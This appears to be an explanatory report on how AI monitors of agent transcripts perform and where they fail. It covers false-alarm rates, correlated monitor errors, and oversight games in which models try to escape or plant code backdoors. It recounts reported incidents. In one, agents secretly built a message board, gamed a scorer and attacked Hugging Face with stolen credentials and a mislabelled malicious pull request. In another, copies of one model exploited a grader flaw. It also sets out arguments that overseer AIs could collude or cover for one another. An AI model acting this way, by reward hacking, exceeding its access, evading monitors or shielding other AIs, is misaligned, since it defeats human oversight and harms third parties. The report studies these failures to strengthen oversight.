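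Comparing many transcripts may work better than scrutinising one. A single failed hacking exercise reveals little about a model, but repeated failures on easy exercises are suspicious if the model solves hard programming problems. METR suggests looking for such patterns across tasks. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, write that a judge that reads one transcript at a time also misses other misconduct, including covert sabotage and organised misuse, when it is visible only across several transcripts. They add that simply giving an agent all the transcripts does not work well when there are many.

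### A million runs

The earlier example of 10,000 transcripts produced mostly false alarms, and the problem grows as misconduct gets rarer. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs and 1 in 1,000 contains misconduct. The monitor catches 95% of the misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent runs. If *p* is the share of runs with misconduct, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

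share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The monitor raises 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are real, and a reviewer would open about 54 flagged runs for each real case. The company could send every flagged run through another check with the same error rates. If the checks make their errors independently, the share of alarms that are real rises quickly.

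| Stage | Real cases remaining | Innocent runs remaining | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| After one check | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| After two checks | about 900 | about 2,500 | 27% |
| After three checks | about 860 | about 125 | 87% |

Catching more misconduct would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 1,000 cases but still flagged 5% of innocent runs would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2%. To make half the alarms real with a single check, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

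The ratio of false alarms to real catches depends heavily on how common misconduct is. OpenTools sums up the rerun as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a far better ratio than the one above. With a 5% false-positive rate and about 80% detection, that ratio implies that roughly 4% of runs contained misconduct. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT doesn't indicate how often agents misbehave in general, so the ratio doesn't predict what a company would see in its ordinary traffic.

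Human reviewers are scarce. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring of its coding agents. At thirty alarms a week, 50,900 alarms would take more than 32 years to review, and the 3,400 left after two checks would take more than two. A summary might cover several alarms, and a company can hire more reviewers, but that probably wouldn't close such a large gap. The work is also hard to sustain. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who also face large numbers of alerts, suffer from burnout.

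Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers one human review per 10,000 agent actions a realistic budget. Benign runs in its experiment averaged 41 actions, so at that rate about one benign run in 250 would raise an alarm, compared with one in 20 at METR's threshold. A million benign runs would then produce about 4,000 false alarms instead of 50,000.

A monitor this strict will also catch less misconduct. METR says its monitors need considerable improvement for uses that can tolerate very few false positives. Redwood converted detection and false-positive rates with the formula logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and found that the results tended to lie on a straight line where false positives were rare. A developer could measure a monitor at a few looser thresholds and extend the line to estimate how much it would catch at a stricter one.

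### When two monitors make the same mistake

The second check in the table works so well because it clears 95% of the innocent runs that the first one flagged. That rate holds only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but two language models may well misread the same things.

Suppose many users ask their agents to delete outdated tests, but the requests are in a file that neither monitor reads. Both monitors then flag the deletions. If one in five of the first monitor's false alarms has a cause like this, the second monitor also flags all 9,990 of those cases, along with about 2,000 of the others. The company is left with about 12,000 false alarms instead of 2,500, and 7% of its alarms are real instead of 27%.

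Shared mistakes also let more misconduct through when a company flags any run that either monitor rates as suspicious. Two monitors that each miss 5% of misconduct would together miss only two or three of the 1,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but 50 if they missed exactly the same cases.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents to do safety research, argues that models may share weights, training data and training methods, which could make their outputs more alike than those of different people. For the same reason, monitors may also make the same mistakes. Running one model twice will remove some random errors, but the model will probably repeat any mistake that comes from its training.

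Companies can combine models from different developers. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends a trio of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for the best coverage across model families, at $0.89 per grade. A pair of small models costs $0.044. At one grade per run, using the trio on a million runs would cost $890,000. Using it only on the 50,900 runs that an earlier monitor had flagged would cost about $45,000.

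Models from different companies may still share much of their training text, so a developer should measure how often they err on the same cases. This requires known examples of both misbehaviour and benign behaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,010 test samples that pair the two, and scores each monitor on both misses and false alarms. A developer could run two monitors on these samples and count how many both get wrong.

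Giving the second check different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. In the deleted-tests example, a second check that could read the user's request would clear the innocent runs, even if it used the same model as the first.

### Counting misconduct without catching all of it

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate does not require anyone to know which particular alarms are real. If a monitor flags a share *q* of all runs, and its error rates are known, then

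p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the monitor flags 50,900 runs in a million, so *q* is 5.09%. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.90 gives the correct answer, 0.1%.

This correction works well when misconduct is common but badly when it is rare. If the company in the example assumed a false-positive rate of 5% but the actual rate was 4.9%, the same 50,900 flags would mean that about 0.2% of runs contained misconduct, twice the company's estimate. If 10% of runs contained misconduct, the same error would barely affect the estimate.

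For rare misconduct, having people review a random sample of the alarms is safer. If they review 2,000 of the 50,900 alarms and find 37 real cases, the estimate is about 940 real cases among all the alarms. Dividing by the 95% detection rate gives about 990 in the full million runs, with a margin of error of roughly a third either way. At two minutes per alarm, the review takes about 67 hours. If the same people had instead read 2,000 runs chosen at random from the full million, they would have expected to find two cases, too few for a useful estimate.

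Both methods take the detection rate from a test such as MALT. If real misconduct is subtler than the test cases, the monitor will catch less of it and the estimate will be too low. The error rates can also change whenever the company changes its agents. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn, in an analysis described by Help Net Security, that a new model behaves differently from the old one from the first day, while the monitor still applies rules made for the old one. A sudden fall in alarms after an upgrade may mean that the agents behave better, or only that the monitor no longer detects their misconduct.

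### Must a monitor be as capable as its target?

MALT gives only a partial answer. GPT-5 was better than o4-mini at finding reward hacking, with a best AUROC of 0.96, while METR put o4-mini's between 0.79 and 0.89. But all the sandbagging in MALT came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than GPT-5 and much older than Astra. The best results therefore come from strong monitors reading the work of weaker agents, whereas a company that has just deployed its best model has to monitor it with a weaker one.

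Size and price are poor predictors of a monitor's quality. Apollo Research's list of models that are rarely worth using as a single judge includes several small models, but also Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, because other models outperform them. GPT-5.4 Nano is also on the list, but it is half of the cheap pair that Apollo recommends, so a small model that is unreliable by itself can evidently still contribute to a group.

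Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between overseer and target directly. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight, and matched Guards and Houdinis of many different strengths. They then rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the ratings:

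chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

The study measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, then estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

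| Game | Which role improves more as models get more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the low figures for nested oversight, which already gives the overseer some help. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, with whatever number of steps works best. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each, for example, would all succeed only 73% of the time.

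These percentages come from curves fitted to fairly simple games, so they don't measure the chance that a real monitor fails. The models in the Houdini role were following instructions to deceive, and pretending to escape from a fictional company is much easier than escaping from a real one. The hidden backdoors were often obvious to people. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The games show that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did little or no better, while more capable Guards improved, so a developer would gain by upgrading its monitor. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from more capable models were no better at deceiving the Guard.

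The Etzionis' comparison with a circuit breaker holds for tasks where skill reaches a ceiling, beyond which extra intelligence brings no benefit. Engels and colleagues expect some tasks to have such a ceiling, and they found one in a simple counting game once models had discovered the best strategy. Checking a car's speed against the legal limit is another such task, since a more intelligent car cannot change the answer unless it can tamper with the speedometer.

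The evidence so far shows no limit to how hard it can become to decide whether a program contains a backdoor or whether an agent's failure is genuine. Unlike a circuit breaker, a guardian that does this work probably has to improve along with its target, as the Etzionis expected in *Keeping AI Legal*.

OpenAI keeps the capability gap between monitor and agent small by using a strong monitor. Help Net Security reports that a frontier reasoning model reviews about 99.9% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents, with a delay of about 30 minutes. When a company's newest agent runs on its best model, however, its only equally strong monitor may be another copy of that model.

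## What happened when investigators used AI to examine a real incident?

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which other copies of the same model took part. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They had no labels like those in MALT to check the AI's findings against, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. But they recorded in detail where the AI helped and where it misled them.

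*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and within days they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many had tasks they could not solve as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the program they believed would score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

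### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to post. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, they contained about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full time.

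The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of sub-agents. To find out which agents had joined the attack, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript a section at a time and listed the entries that seemed relevant, explaining each one and rating its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts for more detail, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set of transcripts.

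The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. The analysis cost roughly $300 per transcript, compared with $0.89 per grade for the trio of monitors that Apollo Research recommends. A company could afford this much analysis after a serious incident, but not for every run.

Even the basic facts reported about the incident depend on the model's judgement. For instance, the figure of 700 attackers comes from one of the sweeps.

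### Where the investigators could check the work

The analysis agents did best at tasks with verifiable answers. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the agents wrote software to estimate it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and comparing it with the estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Where known times were sparse, the error could reach several hours.

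Another check changed the course of the investigation. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack was missing from them. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found authors for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found authors for six, then used a larger sample to estimate that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

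The analysis agent had missed half the authors it could have found, but it was right that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. When the investigators repeated the test with all their transcripts, an analysis agent found a definite or likely author for 99 of 100 messages.

METR had already seen a similar divide between work that is easy to check and work that needs judgement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries. Those weaknesses matter a great deal in an investigation, where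 much of the work is figuring out what a possibly deceptive agent was trying to do.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between the agents on the board.

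Some of the counts were also unreliable. One database that the investigators built from the transcripts contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the agents had actually posted. Wijk and colleagues think much of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a person, it returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

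When an analysis agent misses something, a person has no passage to check, as they would with a false case, and a chart that leaves out half the data can look as convincing as a complete one. An early sweep for deception missed records that the agents had falsified, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

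### The malicious pull request

An analysis agent could find the right evidence and still describe it misleadingly. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) to a private Hugging Face repository. The agent labelled the change as temporary network diagnostics, so anyone at Hugging Face who saw only the label would have thought it was routine maintenance.

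The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators considered its account substantially misleading and had another analysis agent review the episode. The reviewer replied that the original account might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent under investigation had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's approval.

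This is a poor defence. The "board" was the other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack, and they had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent using stolen credentials also had little reason to believe the owner approved.

The review made the account less accurate, which shows in practice the problem with using two monitors that make the same mistakes. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent lied or deliberately played down the deception. But a summary by a model that is merely too sympathetic can mislead readers just as badly.

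This bias matters most for conclusions about intent. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. That finding depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, and an overly charitable reading could easily produce it by mistake. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own scans for severe deception, which were still under way, had found nothing notable.

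A charitable reading can also be correct. One agent wanted a "less suspicious" way to write some code, and an analysis agent argued that it meant less suspicious to a software filter, not to a person. This may be true, but checking it requires reading the surrounding transcript. The bias may also go in the opposite direction, since Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

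### Why spot checks were hard

A person has to understand a message before they can check a summary against it. Many messages on the board were long strings of capitals and abbreviations. The first asked for ideas about a flaw with "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used the flaw's output. A reader who didn't know the task couldn't tell that the agent was asking for help with something impossible.

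The investigators sometimes misread the messages too. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The analysis agents' reports were also hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had more than a thousand pages to check, so they had to defer largely to the agents. They read some passages chosen at random, but an analysis agent had picked most of the passages they read. This made it easier for them to notice a bad summary of a passage than a bad choice of passages.

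The investigators also did much of the writing away from OpenAI's offices, without access to the transcripts. In one episode, an agent was reluctant to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. The analysis agent's account left it unclear whether that agent had gone ahead, and the investigators could no longer check.

### A model investigating its own copies

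Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. Nearly all the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Wijk and colleagues write that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them or deliberately misled them. They noticed no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more likely to collude.

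One investigator half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would try to sabotage this investigation, but expects this will probably change in future.

An analysis agent could also mislead an investigator for reasons other than protecting the agents it was studying. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them. Searching millions of tokens for subtle misconduct is hard, so an analysis agent might skip part of the search and invent a plausible result. The non-existent differences between two sets of transcripts could have been invented this way, although an honest mistake would look the same.

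Using another company's model would have removed the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. An open model running on OpenAI's computers would have avoided that problem but would probably have been less capable. Even a small comparison would have been useful, such as asking two unrelated models to describe the same 50 episodes and reading the passages where the descriptions differed. The investigators could also have added a few transcripts with known misconduct, as in an auditing game, to test whether the analysis agents described it accurately.

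### Could people have done it without AI?

Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would get through about 2.7 million words, which is less than two transcripts at the average length of two million tokens each.

A simple text search for the message board's location was enough for OpenAI to assemble the final set of transcripts, but it couldn't show whether an agent had objected to the attack, planned it, or only read about it. The investigators needed to sort hundreds of agents by what they were doing, which no team of human readers could have done in a week.

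However, the investigators had to trust the AI's judgement more because of their deadline. With several more months, people still couldn't have read everything, but they could have checked every anecdote in the published account against its transcript. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

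### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the material the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to examine either.

They agreed to answer seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded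 OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

As a result, the investigators could examine the test more fully than the training. They reported that an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily, but that training was outside the agreed scope.

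OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to use at first, because OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity content interfered with the analysis. The investigators say it was crucial that OpenAI gave them a version without those filters.

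In some respects, OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had agreed to. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but after the investigators wrote in their drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. By the last visit, it also let them process text ten times as fast. Nine of its researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth.

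OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, which is a valuable assurance but doesn't cover evidence they never saw.

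### The critics and METR's reply

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of an air-crash investigation in this way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two other experts, Arnold and Llerena, object that the only known outside examination took place at OpenAI's discretion. Common Dreams reports that they want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR.

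TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal also questioned the restrictions on the investigators, among other matters, in a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Money is probably a minor part of the problem. METR took no payment for the investigation apart from the free credits, and it could have bought those, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts, and it will need that permission again to investigate the next incident.

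Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. These concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

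This reply is honest, but it supports the critics' main point, because an official with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back. But the investigators did publish much that must have embarrassed OpenAI, including that hundreds of its agents had knowingly gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also acknowledges that their work informed the company's own analysis. There is no obvious reason to doubt the facts the investigators reported, but readers can't know what they would have found if they could have chosen their own questions.

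METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents. The proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, included all three questions about the agents' wider behaviour and training that the agreement left out.

A public body with the power to compel evidence could have asked those questions and demanded the records from before and after the agreed dates. It would then have had even more material to read, so it would also have needed AI, and enough time and staff to check what the AI wrote.

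## Would AI systems report one another or cover for one another?

An overseer AI can read a transcript correctly and still fail if it keeps quiet about the misconduct or makes it sound harmless. OpenAI's investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about the conduct of its own copies. In the Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents and a flawed grader, some copies of one model joined in cheating and some reported it.

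### A hundred copies of one model

Google DeepMind published the experiment as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that they had not set out to test whether the agents would cheat.

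Each agent had its own mathematical persona and isolated workspace. The agents had 71 conjectures to prove, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, where the platform published every proof that its automatic grader accepted. The first agent to get a proof accepted locked that problem for all the others. The agents were told not to cheat and that cheaters would get zero credit.

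When 37 problems had been solved honestly, an agent called prover-theta found the flaw. Other agents found its method in the library and copied it, which let the group claim the other 34 problems within 27 minutes.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Disregarded the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others or complained |
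| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left |

Clark reports that some converts saw false proofs pass without penalty and concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. They also kept losing problems to agents that had done much less work. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) writes that such agents came to treat the automatic checks, rather than their instructions, as the real rules.

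Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 objected. All of them ran on the same model, so this is evidence that copies won't automatically cover for one another. Most of the agents that said nothing didn't know about the cheating.

### Why the objectors could not stop the cheating

Nobody had asked the agents to look for cheaters. After losing a difficult problem, Prover-beta checked the library, worked out what had happened and privately warned three other agents. It then filed formal reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho tested the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several objectors and some of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the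 grader.

These reports went to the feedback channel that nobody was watching, and the agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. At least one warning also came too late to help, since prover-rho wrote in its public post that cheaters had already claimed every problem. An agent that quits in protest can no longer warn anyone, and it leaves the cheaters with one fewer honest competitor.

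The DeepMind researchers argue that agents without legitimate ways to communicate will set up hidden ones, so developers should give them attractive channels that people can audit and monitor. This argument fits what happened before the Hugging Face attack, when agents that were supposed to be isolated built a message board.

The Next Web goes further and claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. The case study doesn't show that, because the method spread largely through the shared library. Without the library, prover-theta might have been the only cheater for much longer, but the other agents would also have had little chance of catching it.

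### How much one unplanned run can show

The run shows that copies of a recent model can report one another without instructions to do so, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would. If the 100 agents had decided independently, 24 objectors would imply an underlying rate of roughly 16% to 32%. But they were reading the same library and one another's messages, so a single early post could have swayed dozens of them, and another group might split quite differently.

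The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the proportions from one group can't be treated as general rates.

A case study like this also can't separate the causes. Competition for problems seems to have pushed the converts into cheating, but losing a problem also led prover-beta to investigate. Prover-phi may have objected partly because it suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation. Repeating the experiment without the first-come lock, or with less obviously artificial problems, would help to show what mattered. Kumari cautions that the study does not show agents can reliably govern themselves in the real world.

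### The argument that overseers would collude

The DeepMind agents were competing for credit on mathematics problems. People have worried for much longer about AI systems that are far more capable than humans and have their own aims.

An overseer and its target can gain from collusion even when their goals differ. For example, the target's goal might be to copy itself to outside computers, while the overseer's is only to keep running. Neither values the other's goal, but if the overseer reports the target, alarmed developers might shut down both. If it stays quiet, each has some chance of achieving its goal. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other.

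Two AI systems might be able to cover for each other without communicating. Each could predict how the other would reason, and keep quiet as long as it expected the same in return. A designer might try to set them against each other, but systems much more intelligent than the designer could find a way to cooperate that the designer had overlooked. On this view, adding more AI overseers wouldn't help, because they would collude too.

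The argument that an AI overseer would cover for other systems assumes that the overseer has lasting aims, expects honesty to damage those aims, and can predict the other systems well. If it expects to survive by reporting and to be shut down when someone else exposes the cover-up, self-interest favours reporting.

### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler replied that designers can choose conditions that make collusion hard to sustain. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the case and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

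| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one honest system | Collusion can continue | Collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions the others can observe | One-off, with little for the others to observe |
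| Knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | Systems lack facts they would need to coordinate |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. A developer that wants reliable answers would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them. It would limit the connections between these systems and give each only the information its job requires. People would choose between plans, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. The developer would not have to trust any single system, because any critic might expose a deceptive answer.

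A small calculation shows why numbers and differences matter. Suppose each overseer that sees some misconduct has a probability *r* of reporting it, and each decides independently. With *n* overseers,

chance that nobody reports = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each overseer has a 10% chance of reporting, one overseer will keep quiet 90% of the time, ten will all keep quiet about 35% of the time, and twenty about 12%. Individually unreliable overseers can therefore be useful as a group if a single report is enough to bring in a person.

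That last condition depends on a choice the developer makes. Gosmar and Dahl reduced false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, but under such a rule one colluding overseer can block an honest one's report. A developer worried about collusion should let a single overseer bring a case to a person and handle the extra false alarms another way.

### Overseers that share a model or training data

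Drexler's reply is much weaker when the overseers are copies of one model. If ten copies always made the same choice, the chance of silence would stay at 90%, the same as with one. If five were copies of one model and five of another, the chance would be 81%. Ten overseers from two developers may therefore offer little more protection than two overseers would.

The DeepMind run suggests that copies don't always make the same choice. Some of its agents cheated while others protested, probably in part because they saw different evidence at different times. So the true figure for ten copies may lie between 35% and 90%. Until a developer has measured how often its copies disagree, it should count them as one witness.

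Misconduct may also spread among copies of a model. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a situation that leads one copy to misbehave may do the same to others, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. If the overseer is another copy of the target, whatever led the target to misbehave may also convince the overseer that the misconduct was acceptable.

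Using models from different developers helps, but much of their training text is the same. That text includes public discussion of AI monitoring, so developers can't keep models from learning how oversight works in general terms. Developers can still withhold specific facts, such as which model produced a transcript, how many other overseers will read it, and what will happen to the target.

Limiting communication between a monitor and its target is difficult because the monitor has to read what the target writes. The target can put a false excuse, a plea or a hidden signal into its transcript. A developer could have another model reword the transcript first, which would probably disrupt signals that depend on exact phrasing. METR's monitors did about as well with agents' reasoning that a model had reworded as with the original, so rewording may lose little evidence. But it wouldn't remove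 a persuasive excuse, and the model doing the rewording would also have to be honest.

Drexler also had in mind AI that answers questions, using fixed models that treat each question as new. Today's agents work for hours, keep memories and watch what other agents do. Prover-theta, for example, saved its discovery in memory for use in future runs. These features push agents towards the left-hand column of the table.

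Drexler's claim still holds against the view that collusion is inevitable, because it requires only that some workable arrangements prevent collusion. But it offers little reassurance to a company whose only monitor is a copy of the agent it watches. Such a company could still satisfy two of Drexler's conditions with little effort by giving the monitor no memory of earlier cases and no way to reply to the agent.

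### Do models favour their own work?

An overseer can go easy on a target unintentionally. One cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own output, or that of related models, too favourably. Panickssery and colleagues studied this in 2024 using text summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models could recognise their own output and tended to favour it. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing, and additional training increased both recognition and bias.

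Early measurements of self-preference counted only how often a model picked its own work over a rival's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that this method can make accurate judgment look like bias, because a model that writes better than its rival should prefer its own work.

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of summaries, each with one of its own and one by a rival, and picks its own 70 times. Independent readers prefer the model's summary in 65 pairs and the rival's in 35. They agree with 60 of the model's 70 choices of its own summary and prefer the rival's in the other 10. The model has then wrongly favoured itself in 10 of the 35 pairs where readers preferred the rival's summary (29%), and wrongly favoured the rival in 5 of the 65 where they preferred the model's (8%). The gap between these error rates is much better evidence of bias than the fact that the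 model picked its own summary 70% of the time.

*Breaking the Mirror* reports that researchers have obtained independent judgements from human preferences, tasks with verifiable answers, and labels from models that had no part in the comparison. It uses labels from such models and tries to reduce self-preference by altering the judge's internal activations.

Labels from uninvolved models may also be biased. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a paper on the quality of written feedback, cites work by Wataoka and colleagues that found the bias persisted when a different model did the judging. They suggest that a judge prefers text resembling patterns it has learned, whoever wrote it. This "familiarity bias" would explain why using another company's model doesn't always solve the problem.

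Models can also disagree with people about text that no AI wrote. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, people and a language model rated feedback from human teaching assistants. The people preferred one assistant's feedback to another's, but the model ranked the two in the opposite order. That disagreement can't come from favoring AI-written text, so self-preference isn't necessarily the cause when a monitor is too lenient.

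*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whether a text is its own or another's also biases its verdict, in both directions. Removing the label is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't remove familiarity bias, because the style of the text remains.

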